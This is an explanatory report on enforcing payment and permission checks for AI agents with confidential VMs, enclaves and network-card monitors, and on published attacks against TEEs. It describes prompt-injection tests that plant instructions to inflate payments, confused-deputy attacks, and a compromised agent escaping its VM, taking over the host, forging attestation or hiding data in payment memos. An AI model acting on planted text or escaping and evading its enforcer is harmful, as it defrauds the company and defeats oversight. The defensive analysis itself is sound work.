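Omega's main advantage is that it can run many agents with little startup time and memory. In the team's tests, a confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start and an ordinary VM about 6.5. Omega started an agent in about 0.1 seconds because the VM around it was already running. With many agents running at once, Omega used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential VMs needed. AMD's technology also limits each server to about 500 confidential VMs, so a design that needed two per agent could run at most about 250 agents.

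These savings matter to a cloud provider that starts thousands of short-lived agents on demand, but a company with one invoice agent would barely notice them. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using records of real requests to Microsoft's cloud. With one confidential VM per agent, the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 38 seconds to start, over 20 times as long as with containers. Omega's delays were close to those of containers.

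The team also ran agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites. Each step took 5 to 20 percent less time than with separate confidential VMs. It took 36 percent longer than with containers, mostly because the containers used a GPU without its confidential mode.

All these figures come from a prototype that lacks the VMPL isolation. The processor therefore did not separate the agents from the policy engine during the tests. Bodea and colleagues instead measured a switch between VMPLs, at about 0.01 milliseconds, and counted how often an agent would need one. With three calls to the platform at the start, two more per turn and two switches per call, a task of *n* turns would need:

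2 × (3 + 2*n*) × 0.01 ms

For ten turns this is about half a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes to reply. The estimate is plausible for the switches alone, but it leaves out any other overhead from the isolation and is not evidence that the isolation works.

### Attacks on the rules, not on the isolation

For the security tests, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use MCP tools. They wrote their own attacks in five categories, with 20 user prompts in each, and gave the agent mock tools that recorded whether it did something harmful. In one test, the user asks for a guitar, and the attacker plants a claim that guitars always come in pairs. In another, the user asks to send a seller $125, and the attacker plants an instruction to add $1,000.

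With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B and no policy, the attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the category. With Omega's policies, none succeeded. In the money transfer test, however, the policy only asks the user to confirm the payment, so counting the attack as blocked assumes that the user notices the wrong amount. That assumption is optimistic, because Claude Code's users approved nearly all permission requests. The invoice company's $500 limit would have stopped the $1,125 transfer without asking anyone.

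Even when the policy blocked an attack, the model sometimes failed to complete the user's task. Without an attack, the model made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts. The planted text reduced this to 71 percent, and the policy raised it only to 81 percent. For a much smaller DeepSeek model, the planted text reduced the rate from 76 to 18 percent, and the policy raised it to 27 percent.

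These results are evidence that the rules work, but not that their placement helps. Every attack used misleading text, which is compromise at level 1, and none ran hostile code against the orchestrator. The same rules inside the harness would presumably have blocked the same attacks. Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the policies meant to stop them, so a score of zero is weak evidence about attacks that a policy's author did not foresee. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

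### An enclave that signs permitted payments

Omega and Airlock control the agent's connections so that it cannot bypass the permission check. For payments, a company doesn't need to control those connections if the payment service accepts only signed orders and an enclave holds the signing key.

Suppose the enclave generates a key pair and the company registers the public key with the payment service. The private key, *k*, never leaves the enclave. To pay an invoice, the agent sends the enclave an order *m* that contains the payee *p*, the amount *a*, a unique order number and an expiry time. With *t* as the day's total so far, the enclave applies this rule:

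if *p* is on the list, *a* ≤ 500 and *t* + *a* ≤ 2,000, set *t* to *t* + *a* and return Sign(*k*, *m*)

Otherwise the enclave returns nothing. The agent then submits the order and the signature to the payment service over any connection it likes.

The $320 payment to the paper supplier goes through. If a compromised agent changes the amount to $3,200 after the enclave has signed, the signature no longer matches and the payment service refuses the order. If the agent skips the enclave, it has no signature. The kernel and the host can't read *k* either, so the limits are designed to hold at levels 2 to 4. Even an open internet connection wouldn't put the payments at risk, although the agent could use it to leak the supplier list.

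This arrangement works only if the signature covers every detail that must not change. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each request carries a signed token. The signature covers the request's number, the requester's role and the customer it belongs to, but not the requested operation, which a separate policy check handles. If a payment service relied on such a token alone, an agent could obtain a token for a $320 payment and attach it to a much larger payment.

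The payment service must also reject repeated requests. In the prototype by Ali and colleagues, an exact copy of a valid request would pass because the tokens do not expire and nothing records which ones an agent has already used. The invoice company needs the order number to stop the agent from submitting the same $320 order ten times. Without the expiry time, the agent could collect $2,000 of signed orders on each of five days and submit all $10,000 at once.

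The code inside the enclave must read the full order. Signing services often accept a hash in place of the document, and an enclave that received only a hash could not tell whether the order was for $320 or $32,000. The daily total also needs protection from a host that restores old data, as in Airlock. The company could instead ask the payment service to enforce the daily limit, since that service receives every order.

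An enclave of this kind needs only code to read a short order, a few rules and a signature routine, so it comes closer to Anderson's third requirement than an enforcer on a full Linux system. It would also add little delay. Ali and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds to create a signature and 0.07 milliseconds to verify one, though not inside an enclave.

Amazon Web Services already lets customers set its key management service to decrypt a secret only for a Nitro enclave with a particular measurement. This ensures that the intended program receives the key, but the program still has to apply the payment policy. A key service that checks only the requester's identity would sign a $900 payment for a compromised agent. Microsoft's proposal to protect an agent's signing key with a TEE has the same weakness.

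The method's biggest limitation is that it protects only actions for which someone else verifies a signature. For the many services that accept an API key instead, the enclave would have to open the encrypted connection and send the payment itself, as OpenShell's supervisor does. This would add networking code to the TCB. Ali and colleagues assume a gateway of this type, which attaches credentials only after it approves an action. A signing enclave also doesn't control which files the agent reads.

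### A second computer on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and software, so an adversary who controls the server's kernel, or even its hypervisor, still has to attack the card from outside. NVIDIA's BlueField-4, for example, has a 64-core processor and handles up to 800 gigabits per second.

NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, security software that runs on the BlueField-4 card and complements OpenShell. OpenShell confines the agent on the server's main processor, while Sentry monitors the agent from the card and can cut it off. The card is on the server's only path to the language model, so Sentry can inspect messages between the agent and the model. If the model proposes a payment, Sentry can read the tool, payee and amount in its reply before the harness acts on them.

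This is a useful place to catch a misled model, but hostile code in the agent's process can make a payment without going through the model. Sentry could detect that payment only in the traffic to the payment service.

Whether that traffic crosses the card depends on the server. In NVIDIA's newest systems, the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the compute node. In the wider system, according to the technology integrator WWT, direct links between GPUs in a rack do not cross a DPU, and InfiniBand links used for training go through other cards. The invoice agent's payment would cross the card because it would travel over Ethernet. Two agents on the same server could presumably exchange messages without using the network.

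### What encryption hides from the card

If the agent opens an encrypted connection directly to the payment service, the card can read the addresses, the ports, and the size and timing of the messages. NVIDIA's firewall rules also work on encrypted traffic, but they apply to connections, not their contents. Like a kernel, the card could block every other destination but could not read the payee or the amount.

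To read the request, a proxy on the card has to be the endpoint of the agent's encrypted connection. The operator configures the agent's machine to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The agent then connects to the proxy, which decrypts the request, applies the rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the payment service. Sentry's gateway works this way, according to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with its description. The gateway is built on Envoy, a general-purpose open-source proxy, so it is a much larger program than a signing enclave needs.

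A compromised agent may reject the proxy's certificate, but then the connection fails, which is safe. It can also encrypt some data before putting it into a request, so the proxy removes one layer of encryption and finds another. An agent could send the supplier list to an accomplice this way, unless the rules restrict destinations or reject contents that the proxy can't read. The method would not help with a payment, because the payment service could not read the order either.

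Even a proxy that can read a request may not check whether the requested action is allowed. Slides from Netdev, a conference on Linux networking, describe a DPU proxy that verifies a token in each request to an MCP tool. It rejects requests with an invalid token and forwards the others with the token unchanged. A compromised agent that holds a valid token could therefore request a payment of any size. To prevent this, the proxy would also need to check the payee and the amount.

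### Reading the agent's memory from outside

A component called Argus gives Sentry a second source of evidence by reading the server's memory from the card, without running any software on the server. NVIDIA says Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel, finds the kernel's records of processes and connections, and compares the running programs with a list of expected hashes. It could detect, for example, that a container has started a command shell it should never need.

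This memory is reliable only while the kernel is uncompromised, though NVIDIA calls it "the authoritative source of truth" about what the system is doing. At level 3, the adversary controls the software that writes those records and could remove a hostile process from the list while it continues to run. Argus would be intact but would read false records. Vault, NVIDIA's file protection for BlueField, is partly exposed to the same attack because it relies on Argus to identify the process behind each file request. Vault also covers only file systems, not the object storage common in clouds, as Lockwood notes in *vera bluefield 4 stx*. The proxy's checks on payments don't depend on the kernel's records.

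Memory inspection also conflicts with confidential VMs. Argus reads memory through direct memory access by a device, which Bodea and colleagues list among the attacks that a confidential VM stops. Putting the agent in a confidential VM would therefore presumably hide it from Argus too, unless the VM shared the relevant memory.

A DPU also differs from a TEE in who controls it. The cloud provider usually manages the DPU and decides what software runs on it, so Sentry can protect a permission check from an intruder who has taken over the host, but not from a dishonest provider. This may be enough for a company that runs its own servers or trusts its provider.

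The evidence on Sentry's performance comes from NVIDIA, which claims that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds and that running it on the card can raise the number of agents a server supports by up to 20 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). Isolation within milliseconds is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but a single payment request might already have been sent by then. For payments, it matters more that the proxy checks the request before forwarding it.

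### Isolation against other adversaries

Some systems use similar hardware without trying to constrain the agent. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the agent, the model and outside applications in separate confidential VMs on a phone or similar device. They separate these components because the companies behind them do not trust one another or the device's operating system. For example, the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and the agent's developer wants to hide the prompts.

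AgenTEE controls which components can communicate but has no permission check on what they request. A payment application in its own VM would keep its credentials away from the agent, but a compromised agent could still ask it to pay $3,200 to a stranger. The application's developer would have to make the application itself enforce any limit on payments. Each VM also opens a network connection to its owner at launch, and AgenTEE has no equivalent of Airlock's restricted mode to close the agent's other routes. The reported overhead of less than 5.15 percent compared with ordinary processes therefore covers keeping the components' secrets from one another, but not checking the agent's actions. It was measured on the same kind of development board as Airlock's timings.

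A November 2026 study by Ali and colleagues examines how much policy, signatures and isolation each contribute to an agent's security. The team generated 2,000 artificial requests, 1,093 of them attacks, and added the protections one at a time. Across ten such sets, an external policy blocked an average of 6.2 percentage points more attacks than ordinary rules based on a user's role. Most of that gain came from one rule that stopped customers from accessing one another's data. Checking signatures or attestation reports added another 0.8 points.

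None of that gain came from hardware isolation, because the prototype has none. Its "isolation" step converts the request to a standard form and hashes it in the same process, and its attestation reports rely on a shared secret instead of a key in a chip. Ali and colleagues state that this is not evidence about TEEs, and they assume that the adversary does not control the host. None of the 1,093 attacks tried to take over the enforcer, so the results do not show that isolation is worth less than one percentage point.

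The team also tested its gateway on recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read planted instructions. The gateway blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals that required an action with side effects, and it left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. Like Omega's results, these figures measure how well the rules work when the enforcer is intact.

### Comparing the placements

If the payment service accepts signed orders, a signing enclave is probably the best of these options for the invoice company because the enclave requires the smallest amount of trusted code and doesn't depend on closing every network route. The company would still need another enforcer for files and other connections. A DPU could do much of that work if the company trusts the provider. Otherwise, a separate confidential VM is more suitable. Omega's design best suits a provider that runs very many agents,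 once a prototype includes the isolation.

The table assumes that each boundary works as designed.

| Placement | Boundary | Adversary covered | What is trusted | Measured cost | Hardware available today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidential VM (Airlock) | Arm CCA and its firmware | Agent's process and kernel, with help from the host | Processor, modified firmware, enforcer's Linux system | 7% longer tasks, on a substitute board | Processors on sale, but the provider must modify the firmware |
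| Privilege levels in one VM (Omega) | VMPLs in AMD SEV-SNP | Agent's process; separately, a hostile host | Processor, monitor, Linux platform and orchestrator, GPU | 36% longer per step than containers, without the VMPL isolation | Yes, if the provider lets the customer's software run at VMPL-0 |
| Enclave that signs payments | Enclave memory | Agent's process, kernel and host, for signed actions only | Processor, enclave code, payment service's checks; on Nitro, also Amazon's hypervisor | 0.02 ms per signature, outside an enclave | Yes: Intel SGX servers, Amazon Nitro Enclaves |
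| Network processor (Sentry) | Separate processor and memory | Agent's process, kernel and a compromised host, for traffic the card can read | Card, its software and whoever manages it | NVIDIA's claims only | Yes, in servers with BlueField-4 |
| Separate VMs for agent, model and applications (AgenTEE) | Arm CCA and its firmware | Host and rival component owners; no check on the agent's actions | Processor and modified firmware | Under 5.15%, on a substitute board | As for Airlock |

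## Attack research: how trusted execution environments have failed

The comparisons of hardware placements so far have assumed that the hardware works as designed, but researchers have repeatedly shown that it may not, on both Intel and AMD processors. A successful attack on a TEE can compromise secrecy, integrity or attestation, and a permission check depends on some of these more than others. An attacker gains little by reading the invoice company's payee list, but can get around the $500 limit by stealing the payment key, tampering with the limit check or passing off another program as the enforcer.

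### Code on the same processor

A side channel leaks information through physical effects such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access. Programs running on the same processor share its caches, so a program can time its own memory accesses to learn which memory another program has used. In 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology used cache timing to recover a cryptographic key from an SGX enclave on the same computer within five minutes.

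Foreshadow (2018) read an enclave's contents by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed. With SGAxe (2020), researchers extracted the keys that Intel's enclave uses to sign attestation reports, which could have let an attacker pose as a genuine Intel machine. Intel issued mitigations for both, but they protect customers only once the machine's operator installs them. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022.

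Intel is retiring SGX. The Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). Intel presents the decision as an adaptation to how clouds use the technology. A company that builds its signing enclave on SGX will eventually have to move it off SGX.

Confidential VMs also share caches with other software on the same machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists side channels among the attacks that AMD's design does not cover. Developers can reduce leaks through these channels with constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data.

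### Control of the host

Most recent software attacks on confidential VMs assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor. These VMs are meant to keep that attacker out, so vendors usually treat the weaknesses behind such attacks as flaws and patch them.

Some attacks reveal secrets. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) exploited the way AMD encrypts memory to leak kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords from SEV-SNP guests. Newer AMD chips have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data. Skyfall, an attack published by a team from ETH Zurich and Google in November 2026, instead reads data that a guest leaves in the processor's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but it had changed the VM's kernel to make the key easier to catch. *SKYFALL*, the team's summary, states that the attack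 also exposes decrypted microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor.

TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX guest uses. In a bulletin about its own products, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says such techniques are known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time code. An adversary would learn little that matters about a $500 limit from memory traces, but could learn the payment key if the signing routine weren't constant-time.

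StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, threatens a permission check more directly because it changes what a program does. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues manipulate a processor component that tracks a program's working memory, without needing to read any of the guest's data. CISPA, the German research centre where they work, reports that they demonstrated attacks on sudo, the Linux program that checks whether a user may run a command as administrator. Sudo is a permission check, so a similar attack could plausibly make an enforcer approve a payment to the wrong payee. AMD has released patches.

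Mior, also from ETH Zurich, is the broadest of these attacks. It interferes with SEV-SNP during server startup and leaves part of the table that records each memory page's owner unprotected. The hypervisor can then read and change a guest's memory. In a second test, the team made a malicious VM's attestation reports describe a harmless one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts and that both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on. However, the attacker also needs control of the server's BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and of a device such as a graphics card. The team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

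Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, corrupted the same table at start-up. Mior exploits a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. Three such attacks in about a year suggest that the start-up process has underlying weaknesses that no single patch fixes. AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall date from August 2026, but The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to send server makers the Skyfall firmware packages only in November and the Mior packages in December. Many servers are therefore probably still vulnerable.

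### A stolen root secret

A customer can normally guard against old flaws by refusing to trust a machine with old firmware. AMD's attestation supports this by giving each firmware version its own signing key. The chip starts from a root seed, *s*(255), and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*(*i* − 1) = Hash(*s*(*i*))

In simplified form, firmware with version number *v* receives *s*(*v*), and the signing key depends on that value. The hash works in only one direction, so an attacker who breaks into version 5 can compute the keys for versions 4 and below but not for version 6.

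In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP server chips. An attacker with the root seed can compute the key for every firmware version, and so forge a report that the firmware is fully updated. The attack needs full control of the host and of the firmware stored on the motherboard, but no physical access.

AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack begins with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the versioned keys are meant to stop a flaw in old firmware from undermining trust in new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that on Milan it still can. The simplest response for the invoice company is to reject reports from Milan chips.

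### Physical access to the memory bus

The memory bus carries data between the processor and the memory modules. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it, but current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way:

*C* = Enc(*K*, *a*, *m*)

Here *K* is the key, *a* the address, *m* the data and *C* the encrypted result. An attacker who watches the bus can tell when a value repeats, and can gradually match encrypted values to known data. If the attacker can put an old *C* back at the same address, it decrypts correctly and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date.

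*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this kind of encryption as a major root cause of the 2025 attacks. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted them because its encryption also changed with every write. Intel discontinued that version partly for performance reasons. Fixing the problem in today's servers would require new hardware.

The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Three attacks in 2025 showed how little this equipment costs:

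- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively observed servers with DDR4 memory and recovered SGX attestation keys.
- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, actively redirected memory accesses on DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP. KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at less than €50.
- In TEE.fail, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers extended WireTap's approach to the newer DDR5 memory, for under $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases attestation keys from fully updated machines.

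Battering RAM also defeated AMD's fix for BadRAM, a 2024 attack. AMD had added a start-up check for different addresses that lead to the same physical memory, but Battering RAM's device behaves normally during that check and redirects addresses only afterward.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, brought active attacks to DDR5. The team built a $159 device that makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads the old value. This could undo a permission check without revealing anything. For example, an enforcer might approve a $320 payment and raise the day's total from $1,580 to $1,900. If that write vanished, the enforcer could later read $1,580 and approve another $320, exceeding the $2,000 limit. The team did not test an enforcer, but it forged attestation reports on TDX and used the device to expose the memory of another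 protected VM.

Intel and AMD both say their designs do not cover such attacks. Intel (2025) stated that its memory encryption offers no integrity or anti-replay protection against physical attackers, and that it would not assign WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended a stronger integrity mode, available on newer Xeon processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode only partly helps against DDRop, because De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers could still forge the measurements of VMs they had launched themselves. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

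| Attack | Platform | What the attacker needs | What the owner loses | Response and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heracles (2025) | SEV-SNP | Host | Secrecy | Ciphertext hiding on newer chips, if enabled |
| StackWarp (2026) | SEV-SNP | Host | Integrity, some keys | Patches released |
| BadFuse, the root-seed attack (2026) | SEV-SNP on Milan | Host and stored firmware | Attestation | AMD sees no need for action |
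| Skyfall (2026) | SEV-SNP | Host | Secrecy, including keys | Microcode in August, platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP, shown on Zen 5 | Host, BIOS and a device | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Firmware in August, platform firmware planned for December |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, DDR4 | Physical access | Secrecy, attestation | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical access and host | Secrecy, integrity; attestation on SGX | Intel: out of scope, but integrity mode helps on newer chips |
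| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access and host | Secrecy, attestation | Both vendors: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One visit, then host | Integrity; on TDX also secrecy and attestation | Researchers notified both vendors in advance |

All of these attacks target Intel or AMD processors. That is only weak evidence that Arm CCA, the basis of Airlock, is more secure, because customers could not rent a processor with CCA until late 2026 and researchers have had little time with real hardware.

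### Faults in the surrounding software

A TEE can also fail when its hardware works correctly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a WhatsApp feature that processes private messages in TEEs. The audit, done before the feature launched, found several vulnerabilities that broke its privacy guarantees, all of which WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has patched. Some arose because the system accepted inputs that the measurement did not cover, or failed to validate what it received. An enforcer that reads its payee list from an unmeasured file would have the same type of fault.

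Even the description of a VM's hardware can be such an input. The host supplies it when the VM starts, and it can contain small programs. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack called BadAML, in which a malicious host uses these programs to run its own code in the guest's kernel. The attack doesn't change the measurement, which does not cover the description.

In October 2025 Trail of Bits disclosed flaws in how eight confidential-computing systems used Linux's standard disk encryption. A host with access to the disk could read and change the data that the VM stored there. This would be as bad as a processor flaw for an enforcer that keeps its rules or payment key on disk.

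Rollback of an encrypted disk to an older copy, which ShieldFS detects, is a separate danger. In its guidance for institutions, Ethereum IPTF lists the consequences as "Policy bypass, double-spend". It recommends using an outside record or a monotonic counter, which is a stored number that can only increase. If the enforcer increases the counter each time it saves the day's total, it can recognise an old copy when it restarts.

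The counter then becomes part of the TCB. *Hello Again* (2026) describes weaknesses in the counters that protect stored security data on Intel and AMD personal computers. An attacker with physical access to a vulnerable machine can try PINs far faster than intended. Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reports that cracking a six-digit PIN takes 20 days instead of 19 years. Affected Winbond memory chips need replacing, while vulnerable AMD computers probably need new BIOS files. These weaknesses matter most for an enforcer on a laptop, which someone can steal. Using an outside service, as ShieldFS does, avoids dependence on a local counter.

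### What a compromised agent could do

At level 3, the adversary controls the agent's VM but not the host. The adversary can run code that times the shared caches, much as the Graz team did in 2017, and can send hostile requests to the enforcer. It cannot mount any of the 2025 and 2026 attacks in the table from this position. An honest host can reduce the side-channel risk by giving the enforcer its own processor cores, and the enforcer's developers can use constant-time code for anything that touches the payment key.

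The adversary therefore has to take control of the host first. This is difficult but realistic, since models escaped from virtual machines in 2026. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes a new flaw in Linux's hypervisor that lets some guests on AMD servers reach the host's memory. It affects only hosts that allow guests to run their own hypervisors, and operators can block it by changing one setting. Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on November 21.

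An adversary could try StackWarp or Skyfall from the host against an enforcer running on an unpatched server. These attacks should worry the invoice company most, because they require only software and directly threaten the comparison and the payment key. If the company can trust the attestation report, it can refuse to release the key unless the report shows patched firmware and microcode.

Mior would be harder for an agent to carry out. It also requires a modified BIOS, although servers that run AI models usually contain the necessary graphics card. It takes effect at start-up, so the adversary would have to restart the server, which would stop the enforcer and erase the payment key from memory. The key would be at risk once the company attested the new enforcer and sent the key again.

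An agent cannot plug in an interposer, so the memory-bus attacks need a human accomplice or an earlier intruder. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that physical access could come through data-centre staff, tampering during delivery, or government compulsion. DDRop needs only one short visit to install the interposer, and the rest of the attack runs in software. An agent that had taken over the host and knew about the interposer could then use it with nobody present.

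### What a forged report does to the company

Suppose an adversary runs a copy of the enforcer with the limit raised to $50,000 and forges an attestation report for it. The report passes every test, so the company encrypts the payment key for the altered copy. The adversary can then pay anyone any amount until the company notices and cancels the key. The genuine enforcer may still be running elsewhere, with its memory and rules intact.

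An attacker can use a stolen attestation key outside the cloud provider's building, so they could buy a server, extract its key in private, and use the key to vouch for a false enforcer. They would still have to divert the company's connection to the false enforcer, which a hostile host could do. The company could not detect the forgery from the signature alone. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that Intel's verification still gave the highest trust level. A company that compares measurements would reject that report, but an attacker could use the same key to sign one with plausible measurements.

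Vendors can revoke a stolen key only once they know about the theft. The TEE.fail team built a bot that issued false reports with a genuine SGX key, and Intel updated its revocation lists so that those reports would fail. Verifiers using an old copy of the list would still accept them.

Attestation can mislead a customer even when nobody has stolen a key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues studied protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection, and found that an attacker could show the customer a genuine TEE's report while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

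Several proposals would let the company check where the enforcer runs as well as what code it runs. Rezabek (2026) compares protocols from Intel and the blockchain company Flashbots that prove a machine belongs to a known provider, and finds that neither is sufficient alone. Intel's is simpler but doesn't cover the host's software. Flashbots' does, but it is harder to deploy. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation operating the machine endorse it. More simply, the company could list the chips on which it expects to run its enforcer and reject reports from any others. This would block a report signed with a key from the attacker's own server, but not one signed with a key stolen from a listed chip.

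### Whether physical attacks should count

Critics of TEEs have concentrated on private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs solve the problems with AI features that send messages to a company's server. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on a user's phone. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg says more bluntly that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

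The vendors reply that they never promised protection against someone with physical access. Asad and colleagues defend this position but point out that the same cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so the customer has to distrust it as the hypervisor's operator while trusting it as the building's owner. RAND's guidance page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* nevertheless repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the memory-bus attacks contradict.

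The critics have the better argument about messaging, because there the suspected adversary owns the servers and has plenty of time to open them. For a permission check, the main adversary is the agent, which can't physically tamper with the server. If the invoice company runs its own server, or trusts its provider to guard the building, the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters fairly little. The company still has to install patches promptly and verify which machine it is dealing with.

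If the company fears the provider itself, it is in the same position as the WhatsApp user, and moving the enforcer into a TEE only makes the key harder to steal. One alternative is a hardware security module, a physically tamper-resistant device that stores keys. Ethereum IPTF considers these modules better protected than TEEs against physical attack, but they are less suited to general computation. Like a signing enclave, the module would have to check the payee and the amount itself.

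## What an intact check still permits: policy benchmarks and documented limits

Even inside a flawless TEE, an enforcer checks only what its policy specifies. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests the effect of the policy separately from the effect of isolation. The researchers ran an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and varied only the agent's permissions. The agent could call either every function in the benchmark or only the functions its task needed. Fewer attacks succeeded with the narrower permissions, although in both settings the kernel isolated the agent and the model saw the same list of functions.

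### Three bad payments that pass

Suppose the invoice company's enforcer is intact and holds the only payment key. It pays only listed payees, up to $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. A misled or compromised agent can still cause three kinds of harm.

- It can pay a false invoice. A dishonest supplier on the list bills the company $480 for paper that never arrived, and the payment passes every test.
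- It can split a payment. An invoice for $1,400 is over the limit, so the agent pays $500, $500 and $400. The day's total is still well under $2,000.
- It can put confidential data in the memo field. If a memo holds 140 characters, the daily limit allows 200,000 payments of one cent, with room for 28 million characters. The recipient has to be a listed payee, so the adversary needs an accomplice there.

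The company can close most of these gaps with more rules. The payee list should contain account numbers, because an attacker can put a supplier's name on a different account. Limits on the number of payments and on each supplier's monthly total make splitting payments less useful. The enforcer can write the memo itself. It can require a matching purchase order and delivery record from a system the agent can't edit, which would catch the false invoice. These rules work the same way on a separate machine as in a TEE.

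### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the caller but can't detect that an email prompted the call.

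*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem with a set *R* of permitted pairs of users and resources. An action is a confused-deputy attack when:

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee who is not allowed to see the salary database asks for its data through an agent that has access. This definition is too narrow for the invoice agent, because its user is allowed to make payments and the person without authority is whoever wrote the email.

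Moving the payment key into a separate enforcer doesn't solve this problem, because the enforcer then becomes a potential deputy. It has to check what the agent is asking for as well as who is asking. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three widely used agent toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account and the amount, are allowed.

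Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, adds that check with lists of permitted values and a ceiling on payments. In one test, a message was planted to redirect a payout to a different account. Two models each attempted the redirected payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. ScopeGate would still allow payment of the false paper invoice, since the payee and the amount are both permitted.

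In the example with two agents, the second also needs to inherit the first one's restrictions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that permissions, budgets and memory access can only shrink when one agent calls another, and that any requirement for human approval carries over. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 percent of policy violations, and agents completed 86.9 percent of their tasks.

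### What the enforcer receives and what the user meant

The user wants the company to pay for goods it ordered, but the enforcer has to decide from only a payee, an amount and a memo. As with rules in the kernel, an enforcer further from the agent's tools often has less information. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a semantic gap. Its monitor sits at the edge of a small virtual machine and receives only paths, network destinations and data, without the name of the tool or the role of each argument. It can therefore enforce only some of the rules that a check on tool calls can.

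Even with full details of each action, a check may miss the harm that comes from combining them. Microsoft gives an example for its Agent Governance Toolkit, the policy library that runs inside the agent's process. The policy allows an agent to read a database and to send Slack messages. The agent reads the customer list and posts it to a public channel. Both actions comply with the policy, and the toolkit does not connect them. The toolkit's policy engine would approve the same two actions if it ran in a TEE.

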